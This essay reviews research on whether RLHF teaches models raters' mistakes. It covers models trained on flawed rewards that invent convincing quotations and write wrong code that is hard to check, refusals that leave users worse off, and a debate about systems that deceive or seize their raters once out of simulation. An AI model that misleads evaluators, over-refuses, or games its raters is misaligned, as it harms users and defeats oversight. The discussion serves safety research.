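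If a developer knows what raters believe, training can account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings and got the best policy in three, though their own analysis attributes one of those results to luck. In the fourth, more than one reward function remained possible even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the rater's choices could never show how much the rater values each kind of success. Even so, the results give developers another reason to ask raters what they think happened.

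The medieval chat is an odd fit for the theory because nobody hid the game. Raters who miss it still underestimate response A, and a policy can avoid being underestimated by refusing, which leaves the user worse off. This is overjustification by Lang's definition. A policy could also avoid the problem with almost no loss to the user by opening its answer with "In your game, you could...", which would tell a hurried rater what they had missed. If the starting model sometimes writes such openings, training might well reinforce them. Some misreadings could therefore teach a harmless habit of restating the context, though that is a guess.

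### Training that made wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce something like deceptive inflation with real human evaluators. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

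They used two reward models for the questions, one trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then had people judge work the models produced before and after training, on 250 questions or problems per task. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced the work.

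| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They tried as hard as before, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few easily misled people can't explain the results.

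After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more believable. In one case, the model made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read and failed less often on obvious cases. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

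Wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often than those from the models trained on flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than more training in general.

### The reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later read the study's code and found a serious problem with the story task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an answer only for how plausible it sounded, not for whether it was true.

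The policy was missing most of each story too, because the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

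They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. When they kept the new model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. So the missing story explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the result.

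Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that real raters can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable point about raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. The original paper had also presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the story task with the general reward model, and they didn't repeat the human study. They inspected the programming task but didn't re-run it. The experiment's code had cut off about a third of that task's problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and the limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only whether this study shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

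The study's measurements of people still hold, because the evaluators had the story and still approved many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. But the claim that this happened under ordinary conditions no longer holds, at least for the stories. The study now looks more like an accidental experiment on missing context, in which the policy learned to sound right because a judge without access to the story rewarded answers that did.

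Wen's setup is still an imperfect model of the medieval chat. In the chat, the policy receives the opening message and can work out what the user wants, whereas Wen's policy usually couldn't have given a well-founded answer however the judge behaved. The corrected run is encouraging because, with the whole story available, its reward model steered the policy towards the truth, even though it had learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, which surely include some misreadings.

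### A narrow habit or a general value

Suppose training does make the policy refuse the question about the king. It could have learned at least three things from the same labels: to refuse questions about games, to refuse when it sees alarming words, or to refuse whenever a hurried rater would want it to. All three fit the misread labels, but they lead to different behaviour on other prompts.

| New case | Avoids games | Avoids alarming words | Predicts a hurried rater |
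|---|---|---|---|
| Poison question, with the game mentioned only at the top of a long chat | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Poison question, with the game mentioned in the same message | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Question about a map, with the game mentioned only at the top | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

The rest of the dataset should count against the first two. Raters will have correctly labeled plenty of harmless questions about games and frozen programs, and a policy that refused those would score badly. Predicting the rater is harder to rule out because it fits the correct labels as well as the incorrect ones.

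A developer could test whether a policy behaves as if it expects raters to miss the message about the video game by moving that message to different points in the chat and measuring how often the policy refuses. The policy might also refuse because it overlooked the message itself, so the developer should ask it separately what the user is doing. If it correctly answers "playing a video game" but still refuses mainly when the message is far up the page, it would be behaving as if it expected the rater to miss the message.

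None of the Shapira, Lang or Wen teams trained a policy on misread labels and then tested it in this way, so the step from a misreading to a general value is an inference. The closest evidence is probably Wen's programming task, where the reward came from two simple tests but some wrong programs also passed tests that the evaluators wrote later. What the model learned from a stand-in for human checking had carried over to actual human checking. But simple tests resemble one another, so the model may have learned only to handle simple inputs, without learning anything about people.

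Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Developers may therefore have trouble finding such habits by looking inside a model, at least with tools built to detect deliberate sabotage.

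### What preference data teaches about refusing

Developers can also look for unwanted lessons in the labels before training. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding what raters in a dataset reward without deciding in advance what to look for. The method turns the two responses in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small network then breaks the difference into 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

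These few features recover 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons with written explanations, 60% of the raters' explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The datasets point in different directions on refusals.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
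| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion when asked | +11 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |

A developer who mixes HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena is training on partly contradictory labels. Movva and colleagues found that Arena users often voted against refusals in favor of toxic content. When the researchers relabeled the harmful examples, the safety score on a benchmark for reward models rose by 37%, with no loss in general performance. Changing one identifiable group of labels changed what the reward model learned, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

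We can't tell from the regression whether misreadings cause excessive refusals. The unsafe lesson in Arena was to refuse too little, and voters there had written the prompts themselves, so most of them presumably knew what they were asking for. HH-RLHF is closer to the medieval example. Its raters disliked responses that engaged with violent requests, but some of those requests may have been jokes or fiction that a rater took literally, and the regression can't separate these from real threats.

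The method is also poorly suited to finding misreadings, because its features describe only the two responses. Adding the prompt didn't improve its predictions, perhaps because responses usually reveal what the user asked. But a refusal to a murderer and a refusal to a gamer can be identical, and only the prompt shows which one is a mistake. A developer who flipped every vote against refusing would also flip the votes of raters who had noticed the game. The features are most useful for picking out a group of labels that somebody should then read in full.

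### Will a capable model learn the raters' errors?

Some researchers expect the problem to get worse as models improve. The best-known statement of this view is point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky writes that raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their answers includes the errors. A system that learns human feedback faithfully will therefore learn to give higher scores to cases that make people err. He argues that if the system then maximizes those scores perfectly, it kills the raters.

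The first half of this argument fits the game chats well. When most raters don't notice the game, a reward model that predicts their mistake gets a better test score than one that predicts what the user wants. A stronger model is more likely to learn that raters skim long chats, while a weaker one might fail to learn this and so end up closer to what the user wants.

The second half is much more disputed. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, since it would presumably lose some value where it is wrong and do fine elsewhere. Wentworth agrees that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere, but he thinks that human ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations, and that strong optimization would find those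 situations.

Wentworth then distinguishes what an AI understands from what it aims for. A capable system will probably have a decent concept of human happiness and a concept of the process that produces its ratings. When high ratings and happiness conflict during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward, so Wentworth expects training to select for systems that pursue high ratings. A powerful system with that aim might deceive the raters, force them to approve, or write high scores into the database.

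Tyre replies that training would punish any attempt to seize the raters, at least in simulation. Tyre also argues that early in training, a model has not yet clearly learned how its ratings are produced, and "don't hurt people" is much simpler to learn, so the model might pick up such values first and keep them. Finally, Tyre points out that GPT-4 seemed fairly general while probably relying on many overlapping rules of thumb rather than planning towards a single goal.

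Wentworth answers that a system which understands its training could tell simulated raters from real ones. It would leave the simulated raters alone, because the real raters would rate it badly for seizing them, but it would seize the real raters once it was out of the simulation. He also addresses rules of thumb, with what he calls a rough claim that a system is general mostly to the extent that it plans using a model of the world. Narrow rules would also fail to cover new dangers. Tyre ends up tentatively persuaded by the logic but wary of applying it to real systems, which may develop in ways neither of them expects.

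One commenter finds the more optimistic arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT but not for much stronger optimizers. Another cites a mathematical result about choosing the highest-rated option when each rating is the true value plus an error. Stronger selection can keep increasing the true value, provided that extreme values are more common than extreme errors. The proof assumes that errors are independent of true value, and a third commenter doubts that they are in the cases that matter. They aren't independent in the game chats, where the misreading lowers the scores of helpful answers in particular.

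This exchange concerns systems that plan around their own training, and nobody in it offers an experiment. The video game example illustrates at most the early steps, in which raters share an error and a good predictor learns it. A policy that refuses because hurried raters would approve is annoying to the gamer, but it is very different from a policy that tries to control its raters.

Tyre also asks whether the problem would go away if raters knew everything relevant. Wentworth thinks it roughly would during training, because the ratings would then match what they are meant to measure. The two could still diverge later, since a system that aims for good ratings and one that aims to help would have behaved identically until then. In the medieval chat, telling the raters about the game would make both aims favour the same answer to that question, but not necessarily to the next one.
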